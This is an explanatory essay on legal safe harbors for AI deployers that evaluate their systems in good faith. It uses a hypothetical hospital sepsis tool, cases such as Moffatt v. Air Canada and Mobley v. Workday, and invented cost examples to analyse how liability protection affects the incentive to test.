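# Safe harbors for deployers who evaluate AI in good faith, and their effect on diligence

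## Deployers, AI evaluation and the forms of legal protection

A deployer is a person or organization that uses an AI system in its own operations or offers it to others, usually without having built it. Hospitals, banks, employers and airlines all do this. A safe harbor is a legal rule that removes or reduces liability for someone who meets stated conditions. Under a safe harbor for deployers, an organization that evaluates an AI system before and during use, or follows a recognized procedure for managing its risks, receives more lenient treatment from courts or regulators if the system does harm. Legislators in several US states have passed or debated such rules, and members of Congress have introduced related bills.

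Few people dispute that deployers should test the AI systems they buy, but they disagree about how legal protection affects that testing. Protection could lead to diligence, meaning effort that makes someone more likely to find a harmful defect and deal with it. It could also lead to paper compliance, where deployers meet a rule's documented conditions without reducing the risk the rule is about. Outsiders have trouble telling the two apart because both produce reports and signatures.

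### A hospital buys a sepsis alarm

Sepsis, the body's runaway reaction to an infection, can kill quickly, and early treatment helps a great deal. Suppose a hospital buys an AI tool that reads vital signs and lab results and raises an alert when it estimates that a patient is at high risk of sepsis. The company that designed and trained the tool is the developer, and the hospital is the deployer. The nurses and physicians who see the alerts and decide how to respond are the professional users. The injured person is a patient who loses a leg because the tool missed her sepsis and treatment came late. She did not choose the tool and probably does not know it exists.

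Suppose also that the developer trained the tool on records from large city hospitals, while this hospital treats an unusual number of dialysis patients, whose blood values look abnormal even when they are stable. The tool does badly on these patients. The developer has no easy way to notice because it does not hold this hospital's records, but the hospital could find out by running the tool over last year's admissions, comparing the alerts with the patients who turned out to have sepsis, and counting the misses in each group. This is local evaluation, which means testing an AI system on the deployer's own data, users and tasks. It takes staff time, so a busy hospital may well skip it.

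The hospital is hypothetical, but its problem is common. In *Understanding Liability Risk from Healthcare AI*, a Stanford policy brief, Mello and Guha (2024) list uneven performance across patient groups among the recurring difficulties in lawsuits over software.

Commentators disagree about who should do the testing. Haykel (2025), in *The Stick, the Carrot, and the Net*, a report for the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, starts from the economic principle that liability should fall on whoever can prevent the harm at the lowest cost, and concludes that this is often the developer, who controls the design, the training data and the safety protocols. That is convincing for a flaw that every customer shares, but much less so for the case of the dialysis patients. The software company Salesforce made the opposite case to the National Telecommunications and Information Administration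 (NTIA), a US government agency that collected public comments on AI accountability, arguing that the customer knows the risk to the people affected and Salesforce does not. Salesforce has an interest in this argument because it sells AI tools, but the argument is reasonable for local faults. NTIA's *Liability Rules and Standards* (2024) records the comment and leaves the allocation of liability to courts, agencies and legislatures.

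### What the hospital answers for without a safe harbor

Most claims over an injury like this one would be for negligence, which is liability for harm caused by a failure to take reasonable care. The patient has to show that the hospital owed her a duty of care, that its conduct fell below the standard of care, and that this caused her injury. The hospital might have been careless in buying the tool on the strength of a sales demonstration or in not evaluating it locally. It might also have been careless in supervising the tool, if nobody checked whether misses went up after a software update. Super Lawyers' *AI in Healthcare*, a guide from a directory of lawyers, predicts claims that a hospital failed to vet or monitor an AI system or to train its staff on it.

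So far this is mostly expectation. Mello and Guha reviewed 803 court cases and found 51 decisions worth close study on physical injury from AI or other software, inside and outside medicine. The hospital cases tend to involve ordinary software. For example, the plaintiffs in *Ambrose v. St. Joseph's Hospital of Atlanta* alleged that a hospital had failed to update the software on a surgical microscope. Because that software did administrative work, they could sue for ordinary negligence rather than medical malpractice. The difference matters for testing because malpractice generally depends on what other specialists would have done. Where that is the benchmark, a hospital that skips local evaluation faces little risk of liability as long as its peers skip it too.

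The hospital is also liable for its employees' mistakes. In *Sampson v. HeartWise Health Systems Corporation* (2023), physicians followed a cardiac screening program that had wrongly classified a young adult with a family history of heart defects as normal. The patient died weeks later. The court let the case go to trial on the allegation that the physicians should have scrutinized the result or reached the right answer themselves. It dismissed the ordinary negligence claim against the developer, partly because the license agreement gave physicians the final decision. The agreement thus helped shift the loss toward the physicians, and a hospital pays for such losses when it employs the physicians.

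A deployer's baseline exposure is the share of the harm it causes that it expects to pay for if no safe harbor applies. For many AI tools, that share is probably well below 100%. Stanford's institute for human-centered AI (HAI) summarizes Mello's view that a poor and opaque model is less likely to lead to a lawsuit than a better one that is easy to understand, because lawyers struggle to prove that the opaque model caused the bad outcome. Tools that keep a person in the loop, as the sepsis alarm does, may bring more liability for hospitals, since a lawyer can point to the moment when the person and the machine both erred. Liability that falls more lightly on worse tools is a poor incentive for diligence, a point that both supporters and opponents of safe harbors can use.

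#### The deployer's own statements

The best-known ruling on deployers whose AI systems talk to the public is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. In November 2022 Jake Moffatt, whose grandmother had just died, asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about bereavement fares. The chatbot answered that a traveler could buy a ticket and apply for the reduced rate within 90 days. A page the chatbot linked to had the correct rule, that the airline does not grant the rate after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, applied for the refund and did not get it.

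Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents, servants or representatives, including its chatbot. Tribunal member Christopher Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website. Because the claim was for negligent misrepresentation, the airline had to take reasonable care to make sure its statements were accurate. Rivers found that it had not done so, and awarded C$650.88 in damages plus interest and fees.

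People usually cite the Air Canada case for the point that a company is responsible for what its chatbot tells customers, but for the question of testing, the gaps in the airline's evidence are more interesting. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about the nature of the chatbot, and the decision doesn't mention testing. An airline with records of checking the chatbot against its fare rules would at least have had an argument under a reasonable-care standard. It would probably also have caught the mistake, since the correct rule was one click away from the chatbot's answer.

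#### Discrimination

An employer that screens applicants with AI can face two kinds of civil rights claims. One is intentional discrimination, which requires a purpose to treat people differently. The other is disparate impact, which requires only that a seemingly neutral practice excludes a protected group at a higher rate without adequate justification, regardless of intent.

The leading case, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* (2024), is against a developer. Derek Mobley, a Black man over forty who has anxiety and depression, says he applied for more than 100 jobs at companies that use Workday's screening software and was rejected every time. One rejection came less than an hour after he applied at 12:55 a.m. Workday replied that it is a software vendor and that the employment statutes do not cover it. Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California let the main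 claims proceed on the theory that Workday acted as the employers' agent. She also restated an older rule, directly relevant to deployers, that an employer cannot escape liability for discrimination by handing its hiring to someone else.

An exchange at the hearing shows why an employer's incentive to test depends on the kind of claim it faces. Lin asked about a vendor that knowingly sells unsuspecting employers a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges. Workday's lawyer conceded that an employer would have to know what was happening before anyone could sue it for intentional discrimination. An employer is therefore safer from that claim if it doesn't look, but ignorance is no defense to a disparate impact claim, which gives the employer a reason to find out. Bloomberg Government's *Workday AI Bias Suit to Go Forward as Age Claim Class Action* notes that in April 2025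 President Trump ordered the Justice Department and the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission to stop using disparate impact in enforcement, which leaves more of that enforcement to private suits like Mobley's.

The case has moved slowly, and no court has yet decided whether the software discriminated against anyone. In May 2025 Lin gave preliminary approval to a nationwide group of applicants with age claims, and more than 15,000 people have joined. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that in June 2026 she also let claims under California law and the federal disability statute go ahead. Law360's case timeline, *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, shows that in July she refused Workday an immediate appeal on whether job applicants can bring disparate-impact claims under the age statute. Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block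 AI Hiring Class Action* (2026), drawing on the court filings, reports that on November 10 Workday asked her to break up the age group and to refuse class status for the other claims. The hearing is on March 9, 2027.

In its latest arguments, Workday calls itself "a software vendor that made none of the decisions they challenge" and stresses that each employer switches on the features, configures them and decides whom to reject. CDF Labor Law (2026), an employment law firm, reports that in May the court declined to make Workday produce the applicant data because the records belong to the employers under its subscription agreement. If Workday is right, employers are both the natural defendants and the natural testers, much as the hospital is for its dialysis patients.

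#### Products liability

Strict liability is liability for harm from a defective product, however careful the defendant was. It applies to those who make or sell the product. A hospital that uses a tool on its patients is normally a user, so strict liability usually falls on the developer instead, if it applies at all. Courts have hesitated to call software a product. According to *AI in health care pushes courts to redefine liability frameworks*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells, they are most reluctant when standalone software only informs or advises, and plaintiffs increasingly press for strict liability when AI is part of a device or the seller markets it as influencing clinical outcomes. A court might or might not apply strict liability to the sepsis alarm.

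A design defect is a danger in the product's plan, so every copy has it. Most states require the plaintiff to show that a reasonable and safer alternative design existed and that the injury was foreseeable. The sepsis patient's lawyers would have to argue, for instance, that the developer could have trained the tool on more dialysis patients, or set a separate alert threshold for them, without making it worse for other patients. Mello and Guha found that courts require more than an error, and that plaintiffs who cannot explain how and why the error happened tend to lose. One claim that survived, *Lowe v. Cerner*, concerned a screen layout that led physicians to believe they had scheduled medication when they had not. A flawed screen layout is much easier to show a jury than flawed numerical weights inside a model.

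Failure to warn is a separate defect. A product that is as safe as possible can still be defective if the seller knew, or should have known, of a danger and did not disclose it. If the developer's own studies showed weak results on dialysis patients and the manual left them out, the patient has a claim that does not depend on showing that the model could have been designed better. If the developer does warn the hospital, and its staff have read that the tool is unreliable for dialysis patients, carrying on as before looks much more like negligence. The section on the learned-intermediary doctrine covers whether the developer must warn the patient herself or only her physician.

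The developer and the hospital can also settle some of this between themselves. Because many developers are competing for hospitals' contracts, Mello and Guha advise hospitals to use their bargaining power to ask for indemnification, a promise by one side to cover certain losses of the other. They suggest that the developer pay for errors in the model's output and the hospital pay for poor deployment or misuse. The dialysis patients fit both categories, since a missed case is an error in the output and using the tool on patients it was never suited to is poor deployment.

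### What protection does to a lawsuit

Suppose the patient sues for negligence, and the hospital had done some local evaluation, good or bad, before turning the tool on. How much that evaluation helps the hospital depends on the form of protection legislators chose.

Under full immunity, the judge dismisses the case once the hospital shows that it met the conditions in the statute, even if a jury might have found some other carelessness, such as ignoring nurses who complained about missed cases. The RISE Act, a federal bill, would give developers a somewhat similar immunity when licensed professionals use their products. Haykel sketches milder versions for developers, including a cap on damages and an immunity that applies only against parties who contracted with the developer, so bystanders can still sue. A cap could easily be extended to deployers, but the contract-based immunity suits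 them badly because patients sign many hospital forms without ever choosing the AI tool.

An affirmative defense defeats a claim if the defendant proves it. A hospital that succeeds ends up in about the same position as under immunity, but it must first hand over its test records and persuade a judge or jury that its testing met the standard, while the patient's experts challenge that testing. SB 813, a California bill, would have offered certified developers this kind of defense against claims of personal injury and property damage. Such a defense does little for a deployer that wants to avoid the cost of litigation, but it does subject the evaluation to scrutiny by someone with a motive to find its flaws.

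Under a rebuttable presumption, a court assumes a fact, such as reasonable care, until the other side disproves it. Colorado's legislators used one in their 2024 AI statute. In a private negligence suit, the presumption may add little, because the patient already has to prove that the hospital was careless. How much it adds depends on how much evidence a court requires to rebut it. It helps more where the deployer would otherwise have to prove its own care. Haykel proposes a rebuttable presumption against developers. If a plaintiff shows that an injury came from a departure from published reliability methods or industry best practice, the court would presume the developer liable until the developer proved otherwise.

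Two other forms of protection mainly concern regulators. A cure period, which Texas has in its AI statute, requires the enforcing authority to notify the deployer and wait a set number of days. If the deployer fixes the problem in that time, there is no case. This suits a missing disclosure but doesn't help a patient who has already lost a leg. Under a reduced penalty, a deployer that tested in good faith is still in violation but pays a smaller fine.

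Under an evidentiary privilege, the patient can still sue, but her lawyers cannot obtain or use the hospital's test results. Companies can sometimes get this protection without a new statute. In *California Federal Court Clarifies Limits On AI Bias Testing*, Maatman, Brown and Underwood describe an order of May 29, 2026 in the *Mobley* case, in which Magistrate Judge Laurel Beeler held that attorney-client privilege protects Workday's bias-testing data because the company's lawyers had curated it. The next month Workday told reporters that it rigorously tests its products to confirm that they do not harm protected groups. That may be true, but the plaintiffs cannot check it against the data. A privilege that depends on lawyers running the test encourages some testing, but it applies regardless of the test's quality.

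Dismissal in favor of the developer releases the hospital from the suit if the patient can proceed against the company that built the tool. The AI LEAD Act, a federal bill, has a similar rule. The patient still has a defendant, at least on paper, but must bring a claim about the model's design rather than the hospital's conduct, and plaintiffs find design claims very hard to sustain.

### What earns the protection

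The form of a safe harbor determines what protection a deployer gets, but what the deployer must do to qualify probably has more influence on whether anyone looks for faults.

The most direct trigger for legal protection is an evaluation, meaning that the hospital ran the tool on its own records, looked at the results and acted on them. This trigger is the closest to diligence but also the hardest for a court to judge, because the court has to decide whether 200 records were enough and whether the hospital should have looked at dialysis patients separately. Haykel observes that AI still lacks clear development and deployment standards against which a court could measure reasonable care.

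Another trigger is following a management framework, such as the AI Risk Management Framework from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, a voluntary guide to assigning responsibilities and to identifying, measuring and handling risks. A hospital can show that it follows a framework with policies, committee minutes and a named official in charge. These may lead to good testing, but a hospital can put many of them in place before running the tool on any local patients.

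Holding a certificate is the easiest condition to verify, since a judge only has to read it, but the certificate's value depends on who issued it. Under SB 813, private bodies chartered by the state's attorney general would have audited developers. Haykel objects that such bodies need paying clients and might compete by being lenient, and that an audit can go out of date within weeks or months as AI systems change. Deployers also use tools in settings the auditor never saw, so a certificate for the sepsis tool doesn't show how well it works in this hospital's dialysis ward.

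### Deployers and outside researchers

The phrase "safe harbor for good-faith AI evaluation" can also refer to legal protection for independent researchers. They probe AI systems for flaws, often without the developer's permission, and worry that a company will sue them for breaking its terms of use or for unauthorized access. Several people who wrote to NTIA wanted to protect such researchers, and perhaps some auditors, when they evaluate AI systems in good faith. Some commenters doubted that a safe harbor should protect the companies that build or use AI from liability for the harm it does.

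There is good reason for that difference in enthusiasm. A researcher's legal risk comes from the act of testing, so protection makes testing less risky and takes little from anyone who is harmed. A deployer's risk comes mostly from the harm its system does to other people, so protection removes some or all of its liability for that harm in the hope that it will test in exchange. Arguments for protecting researchers therefore do not automatically support protecting deployers, although people who lobby for either appeal to good faith.

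### The case for protection and the case against it

Supporters of protection can argue from the example of a hospital that evaluates its sepsis tool locally and finds that it misses cases in dialysis patients. The hospital adds a manual check for those patients and keeps using the tool, because it still catches many cases that tired nurses would miss. If a dialysis patient's sepsis is missed a year later, her lawyers have a document proving that the hospital knew of the problem. A hospital that never tested can say it didn't know, and a patient who argues that it should have known has to prove it without such a document. On this view, present law penalizes evaluation, and protection corrects that. Protection also gives hospitals a definite standard to meet, where courts have so far provided very little guidance. And if hospitals' baseline exposure to liability is low anyway, the threat of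 lawsuits was not producing much testing, so society gives up less by granting protection than it seems to. Mello and Guha also warn that outsized worries about liability can keep hospitals from adopting tools that would help patients.

Opponents reply that a safe harbor rewards deployers for meeting a standard but not for exceeding it. Legislators have to set that standard in advance, for thousands of different tools, and in terms that a cautious trade association will accept, so it will be low. A hospital that has qualified gets no further legal benefit from testing the tool separately on dialysis patients, or from repeating the test after an update. The cheapest way to qualify will be to buy a standard report from a consultant who has an incentive to keep the hospital as a client. The Future Society, a policy organization, warned NTIA of "liability-washing", in which companies commission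 outside audits with the ulterior motive of evading liability. The patient bears the loss from a fault that the hospital had the opportunity to find. As for the incriminating document, opponents can say that the hospital should have to explain why it kept using the tool, and that a court applying ordinary negligence law can already give it credit for the manual check.

Supporters and opponents disagree largely because they have different hospitals in mind. The supporters' argument fits a hospital that would otherwise test nothing, since even a low standard would lead it to do some testing. Opponents are thinking of a hospital that would have tested thoroughly for fear of a lawsuit, and that a safe harbor now allows to stop early.

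## How protection changes the incentive to test

The economics of accident law assumes that people spend money on preventing accidents until another dollar of care saves less than a dollar. *Liability for Accidents* (Shavell 2005) applies this model to strict liability and negligence. For a deployer, care mostly means evaluation, and the saving is the harm it would otherwise have to pay for. A safe harbor changes that saving, so its effect on testing depends on how much the deployer would expect to pay without it.

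### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. An AI tool has a 20% chance of a defect that would cause $1,000,000 of harm. The deployer can skip testing, pay $10,000 for a checklist review of the vendor's documents, or pay $60,000 for real evaluation on its own data. The checklist review catches 20% of defects, and the real evaluation catches 80%. Fixing a defect the deployer has caught costs nothing.

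| Choice | Cost of testing | Expected harm left | Total cost | Deployer's expected bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $200,000p |
| Checklist | $10,000 | $160,000 | $170,000 | $10,000 + $160,000p |
| Real evaluation | $60,000 | $40,000 | $100,000 | $60,000 + $40,000p |

Real evaluation has the lowest total cost, so a deployer that paid for all the harm would choose it, but most deployers don't. In the last column, p is the deployer's baseline exposure, from 0 to 1. The example assumes strict liability for now, so careful testing doesn't excuse the deployer.

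Doing nothing costs the deployer 200,000p, buying the checklist costs 10,000 + 160,000p, and real evaluation costs 60,000 + 40,000p. The first two costs are equal at p = 0.25, and the last two at p of about 0.417. A deployer with an exposure below 0.25 therefore does nothing, one between 0.25 and 0.417 buys the checklist, and only one above 0.417 evaluates properly.

p can easily fall below 0.417. If half of the injured people recover damages and courts put 60% of the fault on the deployer, p is 0.30. Colorado has a rule of this kind for some discrimination suits. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) describes a state law of that year that divides responsibility between developers and deployers according to their relative fault. In *A Model of the Socially Optimal Use of Liability and Regulation*, Shavell (1983) gives two other reasons why exposure falls short of the harm. Victims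 may not sue, particularly when they cannot trace the harm to its source, and the injurer may lack the assets to pay.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) formally models the same problem for AI deployers. Each deployer bears a fraction of the social cost when unverified AI work goes wrong, and chooses how much to spend on verification. Any fraction below one leads to too little verification, and as the fraction approaches zero, verification disappears. In the invented example, by contrast, a deployer with an exposure of 0.5 still makes the efficient choice, because there are only three levels of testing to choose from. Deployers in the model can always reduce verification slightly. In practice a hospital can too, by running the tool on 200 records instead of 2,000.

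The thresholds also depend on how much harm the defect would cause. If the harm is $10,000,000 and everything else stays the same, a deployer chooses real evaluation once its exposure passes about 0.042. Even a weak threat of liability can therefore be enough to motivate serious testing of very dangerous tools.

### A strict safe harbor and a lenient one

Suppose legislators grant full immunity only to deployers that carry out real evaluation. Real evaluation then costs the deployer only $60,000. The checklist still costs $10,000 + $160,000p, so real evaluation becomes cheaper once p exceeds 50,000/160,000 = 0.3125, down from 0.417.

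Suppose the checklist is enough to earn immunity. It costs $10,000 and leaves no liability afterward, so it is cheaper than doing nothing when 200,000p exceeds 10,000, or p > 0.05. It is also cheaper than real evaluation at every level of exposure, because spending the extra $50,000 on real evaluation no longer saves the deployer anything.

| Baseline exposure | No safe harbor | Immunity for real evaluation only | Immunity for the checklist |
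|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.05 | Nothing | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0.05 to 0.25 | Nothing | Nothing | Checklist |
| 0.25 to 0.3125 | Checklist | Checklist | Checklist |
| 0.3125 to 0.417 | Checklist | Real evaluation | Checklist |
| Above 0.417 | Real evaluation | Real evaluation | Checklist |

The lenient harbor has the effects that both its supporters and its opponents predict. Each deployer that moves from doing nothing to completing the checklist reduces total cost by $30,000, and each one that replaces real evaluation with the checklist raises it by $70,000. The harbor therefore reduces total cost only if it brings in more than seven deployers that would have done nothing for every three that it leads to stop evaluating. For the tool that could do $10,000,000 of harm, each deployer that replaces real evaluation with the checklist adds $1,150,000, so the risk from lenient conditions is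 greatest for tools that could do the most harm.

The strict harbor never reduces testing in this example, but some deployers still won't test under it. A deployer with an exposure of 0.10 expects to pay $20,000 if it does nothing, so protection is worth at most $20,000 to it, and it won't spend $60,000 to get it. Immunity is worth least to the deployers that most need an incentive to test. Getting them to test takes some other measure, such as a subsidy, a legal duty to test or a higher chance of having to pay.

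Above an exposure of 0.417, the strict harbor has no effect on testing, because deployers would evaluate without it. It only shifts the remaining loss from deployers to victims. Without the harbor, a deployer with an exposure of 0.5 that evaluates properly expects to pay $20,000 for defects it missed, and victims bear another $20,000. Under the harbor, victims bear the full $40,000.

Immunity is worth more to the deployer when its testing is worse. It removes $40,000p of liability if the deployer did a real evaluation and $160,000p if it used the checklist. Legislators who offer the same immunity for both therefore give the larger reward to the worse testing.

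The assumption that fixes are free also matters. Suppose that a fix costs $100,000 and the statute requires only an evaluation. Without a harbor, a deployer with an exposure of 0.5 that finds the defect will fix it, because it would otherwise expect to pay $500,000. An immune deployer saves nothing by fixing it. It could spend $60,000 on an excellent evaluation, file the report and leave the whole $200,000 of expected harm in place. A harbor that requires good testing but no response to the findings can therefore fail to reduce harm.

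A hospital with immunity still has reasons to be careful. If bad publicity costs it 50 cents for every dollar of harm, real evaluation is worth its price whatever the law does, even under the lenient harbor. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) summarizes research in which firms' reputations often make up for missing information about product safety, though less well as competition increases. It also cites studies in which more liability had little or no effect on safety. Where that is true, a safe harbor would do less damage and less good than the table suggests. Reputation is probably a weak substitute for liability in the sepsis case, since a patient rarely learns that an alarm failed to go off.

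### Negligence already contains a safe harbor

To extend the example to negligence claims, let p now be the share of the harm that a deployer pays when a court finds it careless. Suppose courts require real evaluation and always recognize it. A deployer that evaluates properly spends $60,000 and owes nothing, while one that relies on the checklist expects to pay $10,000 + $160,000p. These costs are the same as under strict liability with the strict safe harbor, so the threshold for p is again 0.3125. If courts judged care perfectly, a statute that protected reasonable care would add nothing, because negligence law already protects it.

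That result assumes a careless deployer pays for all the harm that follows. Courts may instead charge it only for harm that proper care would have prevented. Calfee and Craswell (1985), in *Incentives to Comply with Uncertain Legal Standards*, call these full and incremental damages. With incremental damages, a deployer that did nothing would not pay for harm from defects that real evaluation would have missed. If real evaluation catches everything the checklist catches, the expected cost of doing nothing falls from 200,000p to 160,000p, and the expected cost of the checklist falls to 10,000 + 120,000p. The thresholds return to 0.25 and 0.417. The safe harbor still adds nothing, since a careful deployer owes nothing under either rule.

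The result is different where courts judge care by what peers do, as in malpractice cases. If most hospitals use the checklist, negligence law already works like the lenient safe harbor. Adding a statutory harbor for real evaluation then doesn't help, because a hospital has no reason to pay $60,000 for protection it already gets for $10,000.

Proposals that require more than ordinary care in exchange for protection limit who would seek it. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that private bodies certify AI developers that meet a heightened standard of care, and that certified developers be protected from tort liability when users misuse their models. A similar scheme for deployers would attract only those that feared being found careless under the ordinary standard, or that would pay a lot to avoid a dispute over whether they had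 met it.

### What a safe harbor can add when courts make mistakes

Courts make mistakes, and deployers have to decide how much to test before they know what a court will demand. Calfee and Craswell worked out how this uncertainty affects a firm that minimizes its expected costs. Kolstad, Johnson and Ulen (1987) extended the analysis in *Ex Post Liability for Harm vs. Ex Ante Safety Regulation*. Their notation is convenient here because it measures care directly.

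A firm that takes care x pays C(x) for it. The expected harm is A(x), and R(x) is the chance that a court will find the care insufficient, so the firm's expected cost is C(x) + R(x)A(x). Write x* for the level of care with the lowest total cost to society. At that level, one more unit of care changes the firm's expected cost by

C′(x*)[1 − R(x*)] − q(x*)A(x*),

where C′ is the cost of the extra unit and q is the amount by which it lowers the chance of being found careless. If the whole expression is positive, the firm saves money by taking less care than x*. If it is negative, the firm takes more.

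Uncertainty about liability affects a firm's care in two opposing ways. A firm that may escape liability anyway gains less from reducing the harm. But slightly more care also lowers the chance of paying at all, so it can save the firm far more than the harm it prevents. With incremental damages, a firm that just misses the standard owes almost nothing, so this second effect disappears and uncertainty can only lead to too little care.

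Kolstad and colleagues found that small uncertainty about the legal standard leads people to take too much care, and large uncertainty leads them to take too little. When a court might demand almost anything, an extra week of testing barely changes the odds of being held liable. Their example of large uncertainty was genetic engineering, then a new technology, which they contrasted with car accidents, where the precedents are well established. Local evaluation of AI looks much more like genetic engineering did in 1987. If so, deployers are probably testing too little partly because they cannot tell how much is enough, and a statute that specified this could get them to test more. This is the best economic argument for a safe harbor under negligence, and it holds even if the harbor isn't generous, as long as its terms are clear.

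Deployers also have strong reasons unrelated to safety to want clear rules. Baker and Raskolnikov, in *Harmful Harmless and Beneficial Uncertainty in Law*, argue that a vaguer rule may change companies' behavior only slightly but hurts them directly by raising the risk of disapproval. They say this is why large, well-advised companies will accept less favorable rules if the rules are clear. Legislators could therefore set a demanding condition for protection, since deployers would accept some added burden for the certainty alone.

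A harbor can also make it cheaper to get a lawsuit dismissed. Suppose every injury leads to a suit, and the deployer spends $100,000 on legal fees even if it wins. After real evaluation the chance of an injury is 4%, so early dismissal is worth about $4,000 to the deployer. After the checklist the chance is 16%, so dismissal is worth $16,000. As in the strict liability case, protection is worth more to a deployer that tests badly, so cheap dismissal encourages good testing only if bad testing doesn't qualify for it.

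Finally, a safe harbor can lower the legal standard. Calfee and Craswell show that when lawmakers relax an uncertain standard, firms generally become less careful, though their care usually falls by less than the standard does. Under full damages, this result requires an extra condition, since tightening the standard slightly can occasionally make firms less careful. Relaxing the standard is reasonable if deployers are testing too much out of fear, but a bad idea if they are testing too little, which seems more likely for most AI tools.

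In the invented example, suppose that courts accept the checklist as reasonable care a quarter of the time and wrongly reject real evaluation a quarter of the time. The deployer's expected cost is then 10,000 + 120,000p for the checklist and 60,000 + 10,000p for real evaluation, so it chooses real evaluation only when p is above 0.455. A safe harbor that guarantees protection for real evaluation lowers that threshold to 0.417. If courts instead stopped accepting the checklist but still wrongly rejected real evaluation, the threshold would fall to 0.333. In this example, lenient judgments for careless deployers therefore discourage testing more than unfair judgments against careful ones. A safe harbor corrects only the unfair judgments, and fear of those is a common reason for wanting one.

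Juries may also react to the harbor itself. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites a study by Best and Donohue, which found that juries were less likely to put more than 50% of the fault on victims in states where that finding bars recovery than in states where it only reduces damages. Full immunity creates a similar all-or-nothing outcome. A jury that knows an injured patient will get nothing if the hospital's evaluation was reasonable may decide that it wasn't, which would remove some of the certainty the harbor was meant to provide.

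### Learning how dangerous the tool is

The analysis so far has assumed that the deployer knows the odds and buys a service that removes defects, but much of evaluation is about finding out what the odds are. *Liability and the Incentive to Obtain Information about Risk* (Shavell 1992) studies a potential injurer that doesn't know how dangerous its activity is and can pay to learn. Under strict liability, it acquires the right amount of information and then takes the right amount of care, because it pays for all the harm and so gets the full benefit of knowing what to prevent.

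Negligence gives less definite results. Bajtelsmit and Thistle (2014), in *Liability, Insurance and the Incentive to Obtain Information About Risk*, explain that in Shavell's analysis the outcome depends on whether courts judge the decision to investigate as well as the care that followed. A rule that asks only whether the hospital staffed the alarm properly gives a different incentive from one that also asks whether it should have checked the dialysis patients. (Rules under which liability turns on what the deployer actually knew raise a separate problem, which a later section covers.)

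A negligence rule can also lead to too much investigation. Bajtelsmit and Thistle report Kaplow and Shavell's argument that people will overspend on information if meeting the standard frees them from all liability. The strict safe harbor can have the same effect. Suppose a tool's defect would cause $350,000 of harm, all of which the deployer would have to pay for without immunity. The total cost is $66,000 with the checklist and $74,000 with real evaluation, so the checklist is better for society. The deployer still chooses real evaluation, because it would pay $60,000 with immunity and $66,000 using the checklist without it. The waste is only $8,000 here, but it would add up if legislators demanded elaborate evaluations of every scheduling assistant.

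Bajtelsmit and Thistle show that when liability insurance is available, learning about a risk can leave the potential injurer worse off, even if the information is free. A hospital that hasn't tested can insure against the average risk, but testing may reveal that it is in the expensive group. They also point to evidence that malpractice victims typically recover no more than the policy limit and that physicians rarely pay out of pocket. A well-insured hospital may therefore act as though its exposure were well below what courts would impose, unless its insurer raises the premium after a claim or asks about testing beforehand.

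*Liability Design with Information Acquisition* (Poggi and Strulovici, 2020) contains the formal model closest to a safe harbor for diligence. A firm gathers evidence about whether a product is dangerous, at a cost that rises with time, and then launches or abandons it. The law can penalize the firm only if damage occurs, and the penalty is capped below the full damage. Under a flat penalty, even at the cap, the firm launches on weaker evidence than would be best for society whenever the ratio of possible harm to social benefit exceeds the ratio of the firm's maximum liability to its profit. Poggi and Strulovici show that a penalty that falls as the evidence gets stronger can induce more diligence than a flat one.

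Their result supports rewarding diligence, but protection has to rise steeply with the strength of the evidence. In the invented example, under strict liability and with an exposure of 0.5, real evaluation might earn full immunity and the checklist a 50% reduction in liability. The checklist would then cost the deployer $50,000 in all, against $60,000 for real evaluation, so the deployer would buy the checklist. Any reduction above 37.5% for the checklist would have this effect. A court would also have to tell strong evidence from weak evidence after the accident. In the model the court observes the strength of the evidence directly, which is a generous assumption about a court reading a vendor's validation report.

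Figueroa, Guadalupi and Lemus (2026), in *Regulation and responsible innovation*, are more pessimistic about relying on firms. In their model, which they motivate partly with AI, a firm can use some of its resources to investigate its product's harm before launch, which lowers the product's chance of success. The regulator can investigate only after launch and can fine the firm only with proof of harm. If the expected harm is moderate, the regulator allows products whose harm is unknown, so revealing harm can only get a firm fined. If the expected harm is large, the regulator bans products whose harm is unknown, but sets fines so high that a firm that proves the harm makes no profit. The firm doesn't investigate in either case. Getting it to investigate requires rules that would otherwise be inefficient, such as lower fines for very harmful products. A safe harbor is a concession of this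 sort, and the inefficiency is justified only where the firm can investigate more cheaply than the regulator, as is plausible for a hospital that already holds the patient records.

A narrower argument for immunity applies where no test could have found the harm. Lee, in *Information acquisition and liability for unknowable risk*, studies harm that nobody can know about until some consumers have suffered it. Under strict liability, the seller may test too much in secret, to drop or repair a bad product before the public notices, or too little, for fear that a whistleblower will leak the results. Immunity for the unknowable harm removes both distortions. In practice, it is hard to separate harm that was unknowable from harm that nobody looked for. The sepsis tool's failures on dialysis patients might look unknowable to a hospital that had never split its results by patient group.

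### Minimum standards and the liability behind them

Legislators could require testing instead of rewarding it. Shavell's 1983 paper compares such regulation with liability. In his model, the regulator does not know how much harm each firm might do, so it sets a single standard based on the average risk. Low-risk firms then take too much care and high-risk firms too little. Under liability, firms know their own risks, but their incentive to take care is too weak because some victims don't sue and some firms can't pay.

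Using both regulation and liability is often best. Every firm has to meet the standard, and liability leads the riskier ones to do more than it requires. Because liability also encourages care, the regulator can set the standard lower than it would if regulation stood alone. Kolstad and colleagues reach a similar conclusion through different reasoning. Where uncertainty about negligence leads to too little care, a minimum standard can correct it, and the best minimum is generally below the socially best level of care. In their account, courts did not treat compliance with an agency's standard as a complete defense.

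A low standard for AI testing can work when deployers who meet it can still be held liable, but a safe harbor removes that liability. Suppose legislators take a sensible minimum, written on the understanding that courts can still require more, and make it the condition for immunity. The average deployer may test about as much as before, but a high-risk deployer that used to exceed the minimum for fear of a lawsuit now stops there. The condition for immunity therefore has to be stricter than a minimum that leaves liability in place. Copying an existing voluntary framework into a statute sets the condition too low unless the framework was written to be sufficient on its own.

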